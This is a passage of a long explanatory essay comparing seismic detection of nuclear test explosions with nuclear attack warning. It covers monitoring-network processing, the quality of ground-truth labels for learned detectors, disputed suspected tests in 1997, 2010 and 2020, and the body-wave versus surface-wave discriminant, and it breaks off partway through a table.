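# Seismic detection of nuclear tests and nuclear attack warning: how far real events justify trust in learned detectors

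## What test-ban monitoring and attack warning each have to detect

Test-ban monitoring looks for nuclear test explosions by detecting the waves and radioactive traces they produce. Attack warning detects and assesses signs that a nuclear missile attack is under way. Both look for a rare event among many harmless ones, and in both fields people have built or proposed detectors that learn from data. Seismologists have recordings of real nuclear explosions for these detectors to learn from, including all six of North Korea's tests, but there are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack because none has happened.

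### The treaty and its network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions, military or civil, in any environment. It is not yet in force, so the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna exists only as a preparatory commission. In July 2026, CTBTO (2026) counted 188 signatories and 179 ratifications. The treaty takes effect only once 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Late in 2025, both Russia and the United States threatened to resume testing.

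The International Monitoring System (IMS), the test-ban monitoring network, already operates provisionally. It is planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Seismic stations measure ground motion, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 stations were certified by the end of 2025. These included 45 of the 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 110 of the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which send data on request.

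Certified stations do not always work. A seismic station should deliver more than 98 per cent of its data, according to *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a handbook chapter written mostly by the organisation's staff. At the end of 2024, the primary seismic stations averaged about 88 per cent, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025).

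In *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, says its monitoring network can detect explosions as small as the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. This is the organisation's own claim about its system. The figure is lower than the hypothetical 1,000-ton test that the treaty's negotiators used to compare network designs. Sensitivity varies by location, depending on how near the stations are and how noisy the ground is. The treaty bans nuclear tests of any size, so a 50-ton test would violate it even though the network might not detect it.

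### From the blast to the bulletin

A state that wanted to test in secret would most likely do it underground, because a blast in the air or under water makes a loud, distinctive sound and releases a lot of radioactive material. Coyne and colleagues say that every nuclear explosion since 1980 has been underground, which is why monitoring relies mostly on seismology.

The explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in all directions. The push travels through the Earth as a P wave, a pulse of compression that is the fastest seismic wave. S waves, which shake the rock sideways to their path, travel at a little over half the speed. Seismologists call P and S waves body waves because they pass through the Earth's interior. Surface waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, are slower still. At a station 5,000 kilometres away, the P wave arrives after about eight minutes, the S wave after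 about fifteen, and the surface waves after perhaps twenty-five. Earthquakes also produce all three, but in different proportions. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which typically makes large S waves and small P waves, while an explosion makes relatively strong P waves.

Thirty of the fifty primary stations are arrays, which are clusters of sensors spread over several kilometres. A wave reaches the sensors at slightly different times. Software shifts the recordings to remove these delays and adds them together. In the sum, called a beam, the signal is stronger and much of the random noise cancels. The delays also show which direction the wave came from.

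Then comes detection, which means noticing a signal: deciding, say, that the trace from the GERES array in Germany contains something more than wind and traffic at a given second. The International Data Centre (IDC), the Vienna centre that processes IMS data, uses a simple rule for this. Its software keeps two running averages of the size of the ground motion $x$, a short-term average (STA) over about one second and a long-term average (LTA) over about sixty:

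$$\text{STA}(k) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=0}^{S-1}|x(k-j)|$$

$$\text{LTA}(k) = \left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)\text{LTA}(k-1) + \frac{1}{L}\,\text{STA}(k-S)$$

Here $k$ numbers the samples, and $S$ and $L$ are the lengths of the two windows in samples. A potential detection occurs when the ratio STA/LTA passes a preset threshold. In an example from GERES given by Coyne and colleagues, three beams with different filters reached ratios of 4.4, 7.5 and 3.0 against thresholds of 3.4, 3.5 and 4.0. The first two passed, and the software kept the stronger one. The rule responds to any sudden rise in ground motion, including one caused by a quarry blast.

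Association means grouping signals from several stations into one event. If stations in Norway, Kazakhstan and Australia each record a P wave and the three arrival times fit a single source in Korea, the software enters one event in a list. This is harder than detection because many events happen in a day and many detections belong to no event. The IDC's computers produce a first list about an hour after the recordings come in. They use its rough locations to request data from nearby auxiliary stations, then refine the list twice more. The last automatic version is ready after about six hours.

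The automatic event list still contains many mistakes. Ali and Alamneh write in a conference poster on the IDC's bulletins that automatic processing makes false associations and misses valid events. Human analysts therefore delete events that never happened, separate events that the software merged, and search the recordings for any it missed. Their corrected list is the Reviewed Event Bulletin. As of 2012, the IDC aimed to publish it within ten days, and within 48 hours once the treaty is in force. The CTBTO says all signatories receive the location, magnitude, time and depth of a suspected nuclear explosion within hours.

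Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of size, on which one unit means a tenfold difference in wave amplitude. The bulletin uses more than one kind. Body-wave magnitude, written mb, comes from the first few seconds of the P wave. Surface-wave magnitude, Ms, comes from surface waves that take about twenty seconds per cycle:

$$M_s = \log_{10}\left(\frac{A}{T}\right)_{\max} + B(\Delta)$$

where $A$ is the amplitude, $T$ the period and $B(\Delta)$ a correction for the distance $\Delta$. A magnitude is the product of a recipe, and recipes differ. For the great Sumatra earthquake of 2004 the IDC's mb was 5.7, while the US earthquake centre's was 7.2. The IDC's short time window and narrow frequency band suit explosions, and they cut off most of what a giant earthquake has to show.

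Discrimination means deciding what kind of event it was. An event whose surface waves are unusually weak for its mb, for example, is more likely to be an explosion than an earthquake. The IDC uses only a cautious form of discrimination, called screening, which sets aside events that are confidently not nuclear explosions. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, drawing on 25 years of bulletins, give the shares to expect: 32 per cent screened out, 35 per cent too small to consider (mb below 3.5), 19 per cent with insufficient data and 14 per cent not screened out. More than half of all events therefore never get a screening result. An event that is not screened out is not necessarily a suspected nuclear test. Ali and Alamneh's count of bulletin events works out at about 90 a day, so about a dozen a day are not screened out, far more than the number of nuclear tests.

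The IDC stops at that point and makes the data available to states "for their assessment", in the annual report's words. States decide whether someone has broken the ban. Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but not that the explosive was nuclear. The best evidence of a nuclear explosion is radioactive fission products in the air, if any leak out. Inspectors could also check the site, but states can request an inspection only after the treaty enters into force.

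### From a launch to a decision

Governments keep the details of attack-warning systems secret, so the public knows far less about them than about the IDC, but the general design is known. Satellites with infrared sensors detect a rocket's hot exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars detect the missiles later, once they have climbed above the horizon, and track them to estimate where they will land. Using both kinds of sensor helps because they fail in different ways. For example, a glint of sunlight can trigger a false detection in an infrared sensor without affecting a radar. Officers at a warning centre compare the readings, check that the equipment is working properly and judge whether the attack is real. They send their assessment to the leader who can order retaliation.

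An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast may take less than half that. Detecting the launch, assessing it and passing on an order use up part of this time, so the leader may have only minutes to decide. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for Chatham House, Messmer (2025) lists short decision times and high stress among the key features of a nuclear crisis. She sees a case for machine learning, since a model that sorts sensor data faster could give leaders more time. She also sees a danger that such a model could raise a false alarm, as a Soviet system did in 1983, and that nobody on duty could follow its reasoning.

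| | Test-ban monitoring | Attack warning |
|---|---|---|
| Target event | A nuclear test explosion, most likely underground | A nuclear missile attack in progress |
| Time to decide | Hours for a first alert, days for a reviewed bulletin, no fixed limit for a state's verdict | Minutes |
| Who sees the data | All 188 signatory states | The state that runs the system, and perhaps its allies |
| Cost of a miss | A state tests in secret and may improve its weapons | Leaders lose the chance to act before the missiles land |
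| Cost of a false alarm | Analysts' time; at worst a false accusation | At worst, a nuclear war begun by mistake |
| Past target events | More than 2,000 tests since 1945, but on only ten occasions since 1996 | None |

A false alarm can do far more harm in attack warning than in test-ban monitoring. Seismologists who suspect an explosion can wait for more data and change their minds, and a wrongly accused state can respond. A false attack warning could lead a state to launch missiles in retaliation, and those missiles can't be recalled.

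### Learned detectors and their errors

People chose the few numbers that the STA/LTA rule depends on. In a learned detector, a computer fits the parameters to data. The builders collect many examples and label each one, for instance as "explosion", "earthquake" or "noise". A program then adjusts the parameters, of which a neural network can have millions, until the detector's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The builders then test the detector on recordings not used in the fitting. Not all learned detectors are neural networks. The IDC's NET-VISA, for example, is a probability model of how earthquakes and explosions give rise to detections at stations.

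Messmer contrasts neural networks with rules-based systems, whose decisions people can replicate because the rules are the same each time. This slightly overstates the difference, since a trained network with fixed parameters also gives nearly the same answer to the same input. It is harder to explain why the network gave that answer, or to predict what it will do with an input unlike any of its training examples, as a nuclear attack would be.

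The same two error rates apply whether people or a computer set a detector's parameters. The miss rate is the share of target events that the detector fails to flag. A seismic network that missed one nuclear test in six would have a miss rate of about 17 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share, or sometimes the yearly number, of other events that the detector flags, as when it mistakes one earthquake in a thousand for an explosion. Lowering the threshold for flagging an event usually reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate.

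Neither rate means much without the base rate, which is the fraction of events the detector processes that are real targets. Ali and Alamneh count 815,005 events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin from 2000 to 2024. The only known nuclear tests in that period are North Korea's six, so the base rate is about one in 136,000. A detector that caught all six and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other events would raise about 815 false alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be correct. That would be tolerable in Vienna, where analysts would have one extra event to check about every eleven days, but an attack-warning system that raised false alarms that often would be dangerous.

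The builders of an attack-warning system can count the false alarms it raises in peacetime, but they cannot measure how often it would miss a real attack, because so far there have been none for it to detect.

States already treat learned detectors differently in test-ban monitoring and attack warning. In 2025 a technical working group of the CTBTO's signatories approved NET-VISA to supply the list from which the IDC's analysts start their review. The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a separate agreement that none of the nuclear-armed states has joined, have warned that AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems could raise the risks, as WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reported. A difference in data may explain this. Messmer argues that little data from nuclear crises exists, so a system trained on other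 crises is more likely to misread a nuclear one. But attack warning also leaves less time, fewer outsiders can check its data, and a false alarm could do far more harm. Any of these could justify the caution even if the data were plentiful. Does the record of real explosions justify more trust in a learned seismic detector than in a learned attack-warning detector, or do these other differences mostly explain why states treat them differently?

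## What counts as ground truth for a nuclear explosion

To count the nuclear explosions that a seismic detector misses, somebody has to know which events were nuclear explosions. Ground truth is knowledge of what an event was, obtained independently of the detector being checked. A label is the class that somebody assigned to an example in a data set. An analyst who writes "explosion" next to a seismic recording has given it a label, and that label is also ground truth if the people who set off the bomb confirm it.

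Calling an event a nuclear explosion claims that it released energy at a particular time and place, that it was an explosion rather than an earthquake, and that the energy came from fission rather than chemicals. It also claims that the event had a yield, which is the energy released, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. Evidence can settle one of these claims and leave the others open. For example, radioactive gas drifting over Japan is good evidence of fission but only roughly indicates where it happened.

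### Records kept by the tester

The strongest ground truth comes from the published records of the state that set off the explosion. At the Nevada Test Site, American engineers knew where they had buried each device and when they fired it. They worked out the yield from fission products in the debris, or from the speed of the shock wave through the nearby rock. These records don't depend on distant seismometers, so seismologists can use them to check detection, location, discrimination and yield estimates.

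*High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) needed a catalogue that contained only earthquakes. The seismologists compared their catalogue with an official list of US underground tests and deleted the 21 entries that were within 12 seconds and half a degree of latitude and longitude of a listed explosion. Anyone who trained a detector on the original catalogue and labelled every entry as an earthquake would have mislabelled those 21 nuclear explosions.

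The matches seem reliable, because widening the time window to 18 minutes or the distance limit to 1.5 degrees added no new ones. Narrowing the distance limit to 0.2 degrees removed two. The official list put those two explosions on the southern edge of the test site, while the seismic catalogue put them in the middle. Either the official coordinates were wrong, or the explosions caused the ground above older tests to collapse and the catalogue recorded those collapses instead. Even official records can leave some doubt about which signal belongs to which event.

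Official records can also be incomplete. The US government kept 204 of its tests secret until 1993, and for many tests it has published only a range for the yield, such as "less than 20 kilotons". The Nevada records, however good, only show how a detector performs on explosions in Nevada's rock.

China has published far less about Lop Nor, its test site in Xinjiang. Even the number of tests varies by source. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, gives 45 between 1964 and 1996, while Sokolova, in a talk for a CTBTO conference, gives 48, of which 26 were underground. According to Sokolova, the bulletins of the International Seismological Centre, which collects earthquake reports from around the world, cover only 28 of the 48. Many of the missing tests may have been in the air, where a blast shakes the ground only weakly. Still, finding the gap required a list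 of tests compiled from evidence other than the seismic bulletins.

### What North Korea announced, and what it kept to itself

North Korea announced each of its six tests within hours but did not publish exact coordinates or measured yields. The table gives the IDC's body-wave magnitudes and the rough spread of published yield estimates.

| Date | Magnitude (mb) | Yield estimates (kilotons) | Did radioactive xenon confirm the test? |
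|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.5–1 | Yes. A station in Canada detected it about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 2–7 | No |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 6–16 | Yes. Stations in Japan and Russia detected it about eight weeks later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 6–16 | No conclusive detection |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 10–25 | No |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 50–280 | Partly. South Korea's regulator attributed traces to North Korea, but the IMS found nothing conclusive |

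All six North Korean tests took place in the same mountain area at Punggye-ri, in the country's north-east. Seismologists can locate them very precisely relative to one another. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) maps the six explosions by matching their waveforms, with the fifth test as the zero point. Placing such a map correctly on the globe requires the true position of at least one test. North Korea hasn't given one, but satellite radar showed how the mountain moved in 2017, which provides a check on location that doesn't depend on seismology.

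The yields are much less certain, because every estimate in the table rests mainly on the magnitude. For a well-buried explosion in hard rock, seismologists often use a formula like this one, with the yield $Y$ in kilotons:

$$m_b = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10} Y$$

An error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of almost two. For the 2017 test, the IDC's magnitude of 6.1 gives about 160 kilotons, while the US Geological Survey's 6.3 gives about 290. A deeper explosion of the same yield also produces a smaller magnitude, and outsiders have to guess the depth from the shape of the mountain. Russia's defence minister put the yield of North Korea's first test at 5 to 15 kilotons, many times what seismologists found. North Korea had told China beforehand to expect about four kilotons, which was presumably the planned yield rather than a measurement.

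Xenon is useful because it is a noble gas and seeps through cracks that trap most other fission products. But xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity every five days, so a leak soon fades. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release it. Analysts compare forms of xenon that decay at different rates to estimate roughly how long ago the fission happened. They also use weather models to trace the air back to its source. In April 2013 the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 fitted fission more than fifty days earlier, which matches the February test.

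Nobody found any xenon from North Korea's 2009 test, and seismic recordings alone can't rule out that the explosion came from a few thousand tonnes of chemical explosive in a tunnel. American scientists set off about 1,300 tonnes that way in Nevada in 1993. A chemical explosion is far-fetched given the tests before and after, and the same explanation for the 2017 explosion would require an absurd amount of explosive. People accept the 2009 test as nuclear largely because North Korea said it was and had every means of making it so.

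That is enough to check whether a detector notices explosions and tells them apart from earthquakes. The CTBTO said on 6 February 2026 that its network had detected all six. Yield estimates can't be checked in the same way, because there is no true yield to compare them with.

### When the label comes from the signal

No one has claimed or announced most of the events in a seismic data set, so analysts label them from the same recordings that the detector will receive. If analysts call an event an explosion because its P waves are strong and its S waves weak, a network trained on their labels will learn the same rule. Testing the network on more of their labels measures how well it reproduces their judgments, but not how often the analysts and the network are both wrong about the same event.

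How much this matters depends on how often the labels are wrong. Let $T$ be what the event really was, $L$ the label and $D$ the detector's answer. Then

$$|P(D\neq L)-P(L\neq T)| \;\le\; P(D\neq T) \;\le\; P(D\neq L)+P(L\neq T)$$

If a detector disagrees with its labels 1 per cent of the time, and the labels are wrong 5 per cent of the time, the detector's real error rate is between 4 and 6 per cent rather than the measured 1 per cent. Measuring the labels' error rate requires some ground truth.

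The aftershocks of North Korea's tests show how labels of different quality end up in the same study. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017) compared the six tests with six smaller events from the same area, and the ratio of P to S waves separated the two groups cleanly. North Korea had confirmed the explosions, but no one had confirmed that the smaller events were aftershocks. The IDC's routine processing had found two of them. The researchers found three more by searching for signals that resembled the explosions, and one by searching for signals that resembled the known aftershocks. The labels are very probably right, since a damaged mountain keeps shifting after an explosion. But because four of the six aftershocks were found by their similarity to earlier events, one with an unusual signal would have been less likely to get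 into the comparison.

A similar problem arises in *Properties of three seismic events in September 2017* (2017). The researchers wanted to identify a magnitude 3.4 event near the test site. They first tried their method on two larger events whose nature they took as settled: North Korea's sixth nuclear test, and a magnitude 4.6 event minutes later that seismologists think was a collapse. The method produces a number $\zeta$, which is near 1 for an explosion and near −1 for a collapse. It was 0.85 for the test and −0.92 for the collapse. The researchers took this agreement with "widely accepted conclusions" as a sign that the method was reliable. The agreement is a real check for the explosion, which North Korea had announced, but a weaker one for the collapse, because the conclusions about it came largely from other seismologists looking at seismic waves.

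Another weakness of bulletin labels is that an event nobody noticed has no label. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) uses waveform cross-correlation to find such events. The software takes the recording of a known event as a template, compares it with new data and flags stretches with a similar shape, even when they are too faint for the STA/LTA rule. When IDC analysts reviewed lists made this way in earlier experiments, they confirmed 50 to 70 per cent more events than the Reviewed Event Bulletin contained. The extra events met the bulletin's criteria. A learned detector that found them would score badly against the bulletin, because each one would count as a false alarm.

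### Explosions that stand in for nuclear ones

A surrogate is an event used in place of the target event, and the people who run it can know everything about it. In October 2023, American scientists set off 16.3 tonnes of chemical explosive in a tunnel at the old Nevada test site. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the blast as one of a series of seven experiments, none of which uses the special nuclear material that a bomb needs. Popular Science's *How an underground explosion in Nevada will help the US* reported that the US Geological Survey gave the blast a magnitude of 1.7 and timed it to the second.

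The time, place, size and depth of a planned chemical explosion are as certain as anything in seismology. Scientists can therefore use one to test how faint a signal a network can detect, how accurately the network locates the source, and whether the measured ratio of P to S waves looks like that of an explosion. A chemical explosion can't show how much xenon a nuclear bomb would leak, although the scientists packed tracer gases into some of the charges to study how gas escapes. A small chemical blast in one kind of rock also may not make the same waves as a nuclear test in another.

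Simulated signals come last. The programmer chooses whether each one is an explosion, so the label can't be wrong, but the signal is only as realistic as the physics in the program. Testing a detector on simulated signals can reveal that it fails on a case its builders thought easy, but a detector that passes may still fail on real signals.

These distinctions matter most when a state denies that a test took place. Three suspected secret nuclear tests show why.

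### The Kara Sea, August 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested its largest bombs. Russia had signed the test-ban treaty less than a year earlier. American intelligence had seen activity at the test site that looked like preparations for a test. Some officials thought the seismic signal looked like an explosion, and by the end of the month newspapers had reported their suspicion, which Russia denied.

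The 1997 event was suspected of being a nuclear test because it seemed to coincide in time and place with activity at the Novaya Zemlya test site. Seismologists who used more stations located it under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim, seismologists at Columbia University, then compared recordings of the event from Kevo in northern Finland with the same station's recording of a 1990 Soviet nuclear test on Novaya Zemlya. The 1997 event had much stronger S waves relative to its P waves, as one would expect of an earthquake. The activity at the test site was unrelated to the signal.

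Scientists at NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, also found a smaller event from the same place about four hours later. Many people took it for an aftershock, which they saw as further evidence that the first event was an earthquake. This argument looks weaker now, because North Korea's last two tests also had aftershocks.

In November 1997, after a panel of outside experts had reviewed the evidence, the CIA accepted that the event was not a nuclear test, but did not settle what it was. Nobody inspected the seabed, so no one obtained ground truth in the strict sense. The correction relied on the same kind of data as the mistake, but the data came from better placed stations and were compared with one recording of a real explosion. That recording had a reliable label because the Soviet Union had announced the 1990 test.

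### North Korea, May 2010

The next case began with radioactive traces rather than a seismic signal. In mid-May 2010, a station in South Korea detected radioactive xenon, and stations in Japan and Russia detected other fission products. Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish physicist who had spent his career analysing such traces, argued in 2012 that North Korea had carried out two small nuclear tests that spring, with yields of 50 to 200 tons. He later concluded that there had been only one test, on about 11 May.

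His main evidence was barium-140 and the lanthanum-140 that it decays into. Lanthanum builds up at a known rate after fission makes the barium, so the ratio of their radioactivity $A$ works as a clock:

$$\frac{A_{\text{La}}}{A_{\text{Ba}}} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{La}}}{\lambda_{\text{La}}-\lambda_{\text{Ba}}}\left(1-e^{-(\lambda_{\text{La}}-\lambda_{\text{Ba}})t}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the time since fission and each $\lambda$ is a decay rate. The half-lives are about 12.8 days for barium and 1.7 days for lanthanum. The ratio is about 0.35 after one day and 0.88 after four, and it levels off at 1.15, so it can date the fission precisely for about a week. De Geer's samples pointed to a sudden burst of fission a few days earlier. Barium is a solid and shouldn't escape from a sealed tunnel, but it forms from xenon-140, a gas that lasts only seconds. The gas must therefore have leaked almost at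 once and turned into barium outside. A reactor in normal operation would not produce this pattern, because it makes fission products continuously.

But an underground explosion also produces seismic waves, and the IDC's bulletin listed no matching event. David Schaff, Kim and Richards used templates from the known tests to search recordings from Mudanjiang, a Chinese station a few hundred kilometres from the test site. They found nothing on the days De Geer had proposed, and calculated that they would have detected a well-buried explosion of about one ton.

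Even if North Korea had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large cavity, a trick called decoupling, the yield would still have been below De Geer's range. The cavity gives the hot gas room to expand, so less of its energy goes into seismic waves. According to Liang's summary of a 2012 report by the US National Academies, the best decoupling on record cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the factor in harder rock would be more like 20 to 40. A test that looked smaller than one ton could then have been at most 40 tons in North Korea's rock, just below De Geer's range. Even that would have required a near-perfect cavity that also leaked gas within seconds.

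In 2015 two other seismologists, Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen, did find a tiny event that had occurred near the test site on 12 May 2010. They judged from its P and S waves that it was an explosion, and estimated its magnitude at 1.4 and its yield at about three tons. In 2017 Kim, Richards and colleagues examined the same event using more stations in north-eastern China. They concluded that its P and S waves looked like those of a small earthquake.

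The seismic case for a test in May 2010 now looks poor, but no one has given a fully convincing explanation of the barium. Some critics have suggested a release from a reactor or laboratory, though nobody has identified one. The radioactive traces are good evidence, independent of seismology, that sudden fission took place somewhere upwind. But they don't tie the fission to the exact place and time of the 12 May event, so they can't serve as ground truth for labelling that event a nuclear explosion.

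### Lop Nor, June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests and hidden them by decoupling. He named one date, 22 June 2020. Liang notes that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the treaty.

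Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the details on 17 February. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had measured an "explosion" of magnitude 2.75 from 720 kilometres away, according to Reuters' *US claims China carried out secret nuclear test with new details* (2026). He said the source was Lop Nor. The station was PS23, part of the IMS. Yeaw said that the event was almost certainly an explosion, and "a singular explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He did not present any radioactive traces, satellite images or intercepted messages.

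China's foreign ministry had already called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. China has an interest in denying a secret test. The United States also has an interest in the dispute, since it announced in October 2025 that it would start testing again "on an equal basis" with others.

The CTBTO first said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test that day. On 17 February it added that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18 UTC on the day in question. Both were far below the 500 tons or so at which the network can identify an explosion, and the CTBTO said it could not confidently determine their cause from these recordings alone. The two statements are compatible because the network can record events that are too small for it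 to identify.

The CTBTO also published coordinates for the two events. They are nearly 60 kilometres apart, and both are roughly 100 kilometres from where China fired its last declared tests. The distance from the test site doesn't rule it out, because locations of such faint events can easily be off by that much. But the two locations fit poorly with Yeaw's account of a single explosion. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity could produce two jolts close together, and so could a pair of earthquakes.

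NORSAR found the signal independently. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, which fits an explosion. But NORSAR had only one station with a good recording, and an earthquake's S waves are stronger in some directions than in others, so an earthquake could also have produced weak S waves at that station. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's seismology and verification work, told NPR that a natural event was still possible and that "we can't really confirm or deny" a test.

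If it was an explosion, its magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about five tons in the formula for hard rock. If China had decoupled the blast by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield would have been roughly 100 to 200 tons, about the size of test that DiNanno said China was preparing. The magnitude is therefore consistent with the American account. But Christopher Wright, an independent analyst, told Science that the shaking could also have come from a chemical explosion of "only a few to several tons", which a mine or a construction crew might set off. The formula is unreliable for such small blasts. It gives a magnitude of 3.1 for the 16.3 tonnes that American scientists exploded in Nevada in 2023, but the measured magnitude was 1.7. Nevada's softer rock and a different magnitude scale probably account for much of the gap.

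*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing in the images that supported or contradicted the charge. CSIS also searched public earthquake databases and found no event at the test site. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away, 80 minutes after the alleged test. But a missing record means little for an event this small, since the IDC's bulletin is, by Kitov's estimate, complete around Lop Nor only down to about magnitude 4.0.

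Kitov reprocessed the IMS data for 21 to 23 June 2020, using 76 templates from past events to search an area about 750 kilometres across. The Reviewed Event Bulletin has one event there in those three days, apparently the same one that CSIS found. Kitov's software found 30, of which 12 were on 22 June. Analysts haven't reviewed them, and Kitov does not single out the signal at 09:18. Twenty of the 30 came between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which he takes as a hint that most were mine blasts or other industrial activity. His result doesn't rule out a nuclear test at 09:18, but it does show that a small signal on a given day is weak evidence of one, because a search of any date would probably find a faint event within a few hundred kilometres of Lop Nor.

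A larger event would have been much easier to judge. In February 2022, a signal of magnitude 4.8 came from near the test site. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) compared it with recordings of earlier earthquakes and of China's nuclear tests, and found it more like the earthquakes. No such comparison exists for the 2020 signal, which had a magnitude of 2.75. The ten Chinese tests documented between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to *Not My Fault*, a newspaper column by the seismologist Lori Dengler (2026). The smallest of them made waves more than a hundred times larger than the 2020 signal. Liang cites a 2020 report that templates from old tests might let the network detect explosions of a few tons. That would help someone notice a small test at Lop Nor, but it would not show that the blast was nuclear.

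Better evidence probably exists. China has a dense network of seismometers, and Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists "surely have such data sets" for the area, but China has not released them. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, the State Department was already complaining in 2020 that China blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. The United States may also have intelligence that it hasn't shown. Inspectors could look for an underground cavity, but only once the treaty is in force.

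The United States has been using chemical explosions as surrogates for the kind of test it accuses China of conducting. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* reported that the US set one off in the same Nevada tunnel complex on 30 September 2026 to study decoupled, or muffled, blasts. The recordings will show what a muffled explosion looks like when its details are known. They may make the next suspicious signal easier to judge, but they can't be used to establish what happened at Lop Nor in 2020.

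Seismologists studied all three suspected tests using the same physics they apply to announced ones, and partly the same network, but they had no one who knew the answer and was willing to give it. They reached a near-consensus on the Kara Sea event after about ten weeks, without outside confirmation. Sixteen years after the suspected test of May 2010, the radioactive traces and the seismic recordings still support different conclusions. The only people who could settle the Lop Nor case are in governments with a stake in the answer.

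Disputed events limit how well anyone can test a detector. A careful builder leaves them out of the data, because a wrong label is worse than none. The nuclear tests that remain are the ones that were easy to identify, mostly because they were large or openly announced. An error rate measured on them could be accurate and still be little help in predicting whether the detector would catch a muffled blast of a hundred tons, which is what a state trying to cheat would be most likely to set off.

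## How explosions are told from earthquakes, and how real tests corrected the methods

Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes using discriminants, which are measured quantities whose values differ between the two. They plot the values for events of known type, draw a line between the two groups, and classify a new event by the side it falls on. Most of the explosions used to draw the line were American and Soviet tests from the Cold War. North Korea later tested at a new site, and one long-established method nearly failed on those explosions.

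### Body waves against surface waves

An underground explosion has a small source and is over in a fraction of a second. An earthquake of similar size usually involves slip along a kilometre or more of fault, which takes longer. The explosion therefore puts more of its energy into rapid vibrations. Woods, Kedar and Helmberger (1993), in *ML:Mo as a Regional Seismic Discriminant*, describe explosions as "significantly richer in short-period energy" than earthquakes. Body-wave magnitude (mb) measures vibrations that each take about a second, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) measures ones that take about twenty seconds. At the same mb, an explosion should therefore have a smaller Ms than an earthquake.

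The IDC turned this into a screening rule known as mb:Ms. Koch (2010), in *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*, gives the line that it used at the time:

$$M_s = 1.25\,m_b - 2.2$$

The software screened out an event as an earthquake if its Ms was above the line by more than a margin for measurement error. At mb 5.0, for instance, the line is at Ms 4.05, so an event with an Ms of 4.8 would be well above it and one with an Ms of 3.6 well below.

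North Korea's 2009 test had a body-wave magnitude (mb) of 4.5 and a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) of 3.6. At that mb, the screening line is at an Ms of 3.4, so the test fell on the earthquake side. Only the margin for error kept the software from screening it out. Koch says the 2006 test had come similarly close to being screened out.

Koch checked whether a measurement error had raised the 2009 figure. The IDC's Ms was an average over fifteen stations. Six read 0.2 to 0.5 above the average, and nearly all the high readings came from stations west and north-west of the test site. One of the low readings came from a station where Koch could find no surface wave above the noise. He then found usable surface waves at seven more IMS stations, mostly in the same direction as the high readings. Adding these raised the average to 3.74, and a German national network gave a value about 0.1 higher still.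 The high figure was therefore not just the result of a few bad readings. With the extra readings, the software might well have screened out a nuclear test as an earthquake.

The later tests fit the same pattern. Kitov and Rozhkov list the IDC's magnitudes for all six, though there is no IDC surface-wave magnitude for 2006. Stroujkova and Bonner, who studied the 2006 surface waves with their own software, called that test's Ms anomalous. For the other five, the old line gives these results:

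| Test | mb | Ms | Old line at this mb | Ms minus line | mb minus Ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 4.51 | 3.56 | 3.44 | +0.12 | 0.95 |
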